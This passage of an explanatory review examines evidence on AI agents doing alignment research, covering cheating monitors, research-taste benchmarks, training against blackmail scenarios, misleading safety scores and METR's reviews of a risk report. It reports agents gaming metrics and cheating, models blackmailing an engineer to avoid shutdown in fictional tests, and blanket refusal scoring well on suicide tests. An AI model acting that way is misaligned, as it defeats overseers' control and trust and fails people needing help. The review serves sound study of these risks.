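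A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, and some had disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But both monitors use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the monitors may miss behaviour that the model does not recognise as cheating.

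### When the score depends on knowing the answer

In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is harder to score in real life, where people may face it when AI does work they cannot check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000.

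The researchers could compute that percentage because they had the correct labels. People who need the method in practice will not have labels, so they must trust that a method selected on questions with known answers also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Choosing experiments with and without a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) studied a less mechanical skill, choosing which experiment to run next. In eight machine-learning tasks, an AI model or a human expert planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Everyone had the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

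A model's efficiency multiplier is the computing time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

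The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that a program can score quickly and accurately. To test how much this mattered, they made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

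This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on measurability in AI research, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. But it covered only four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The models lost the validation data along with the score, so missing examples may explain part of the decline. No human attempted the hidden-score versions, so experts' performance might drop just as much. Opus 5.0 partly made up for the missing score by building its own test sets, often from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained.

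### Judging research proposals

In TasteVal, the outcome of an experiment eventually corrects a bad choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests judgement without that correction. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time.

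Even the 60% score may overstate the models' ability. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had arbitrary, unrelated preferences, the best would still score about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and rose similarly in a second format. All the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

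The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it describes the clearest cases, not how well experts judge proposals in general. Ten researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals. Before discussing them, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% among judgements that researchers had discussed with a colleague and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs to which the researcher had given clearly different scores.

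It is also unknown whether the experts were right, because the benchmark measures agreement with them rather than how the projects turned out. According to the schedule in the paper, they spent about six minutes reading and rating each proposal and four minutes discussing it. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally have had better judgement, but scores this close to chance are no evidence of that.

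Comparing TASTE with TasteVal suggests that AI does better when it can measure results, but the two differ in much more than that. TasteVal allows many attempts on a fixed problem, while TASTE requires one verdict on whether a problem is worth pursuing. Some errors also occurred because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions warned against this. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs, so better prompting or training might close some of the gap.

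### A better test score and an unchanged audit

The easiest way to study whether success on a clear measure carries over to other situations is to train a model on that measure and then test it elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that give a model a reason to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

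| Training examples | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

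The last two rows have equally good test scores. But training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, whereas the model trained to give advice did best in that audit. The advice examples looked quite unlike the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

Training on the test scenarios therefore left most of the problem in place and made the test less able to detect it. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

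Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the advice examples taught the reasons for good behaviour. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour in the test was 19% instead of 1%. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

Chen and colleagues' methods did carry over to new tests, but they were developed against a broader measure. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions, and when they had only one benchmark, their results also failed to generalise. The new tests were also closer to the original ones. A method for reducing deception had to reduce deception in a new setting, while Kutasov and colleagues' audit looked for many kinds of misbehaviour that the training scenarios did not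 contain.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used the Petri audit as the score to optimize. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect result, compared with 72% for the released model. Using the audit as a target makes it weaker evidence, for the same reason that training on the blackmail scenarios did.

### Scores that miss the point

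A safety score can also measure the wrong thing from the start. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question does well on a test that counts refusals, but it fails people who need help. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

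According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, when researchers at Arcadia Impact ran their own automated safety projects, the agents often improved the chosen metric while misunderstanding what the researchers wanted, and sometimes cheated brazenly. A run could produce a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon, and people who read them often came away with wrong impressions, which weakens human review as a safeguard.

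*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that such errors could add up to a badly misleading case for safety even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. A decision to release a model rests on many pieces of research, and their mistakes may be related because the AI agents doing the research share weights and training data.

Suppose five studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes them all miss it, the chance is at least 1 in 20, and the five reports might look the same in both cases.

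Human researchers share blind spots too, so this is an objection to overconfidence more than to AI. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He suggests that AI could do a large amount of measurable work on the tools people use to evaluate hard-to-judge work, such as methods for detecting deception. That would help if researchers can test the tools on cases where they know the answer, such as models they have trained to deceive. Even then, the tools might not work on cases where the answer is unknown.

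### One company's evidence and an outside review

There is little evidence for a rule that people should trust AI with safety work that has a clear score and keep the rest for themselves. Only the hidden-score version of TasteVal varied the score while keeping the tasks the same. In the blackmail experiment, a clear score improved, but trust would have been a mistake. None of the studies measured how often an AI researcher makes a serious error in real use.

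Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models and often used them as graders. TasteVal, from P-Zero Research, is an exception. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models can do safety research, so the comparison with 28 researchers needs to be repeated outside the company, with humans who can see their scores and try again. Results that reflect badly on Anthropic, including the near-chance scores on TASTE and the hidden weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, are easier to believe.

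METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic justifies trust in its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims that people do not want) was unlikely. It first claimed that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

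Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Limited capability is a reasonable basis for trusting a model, but it provides little evidence about whether the next model can be trusted. In a second review, with much greater access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. As models improve, developers will no longer be able to rely on limited capability and will need evidence about how models behave when they are capable of doing serious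 harm.
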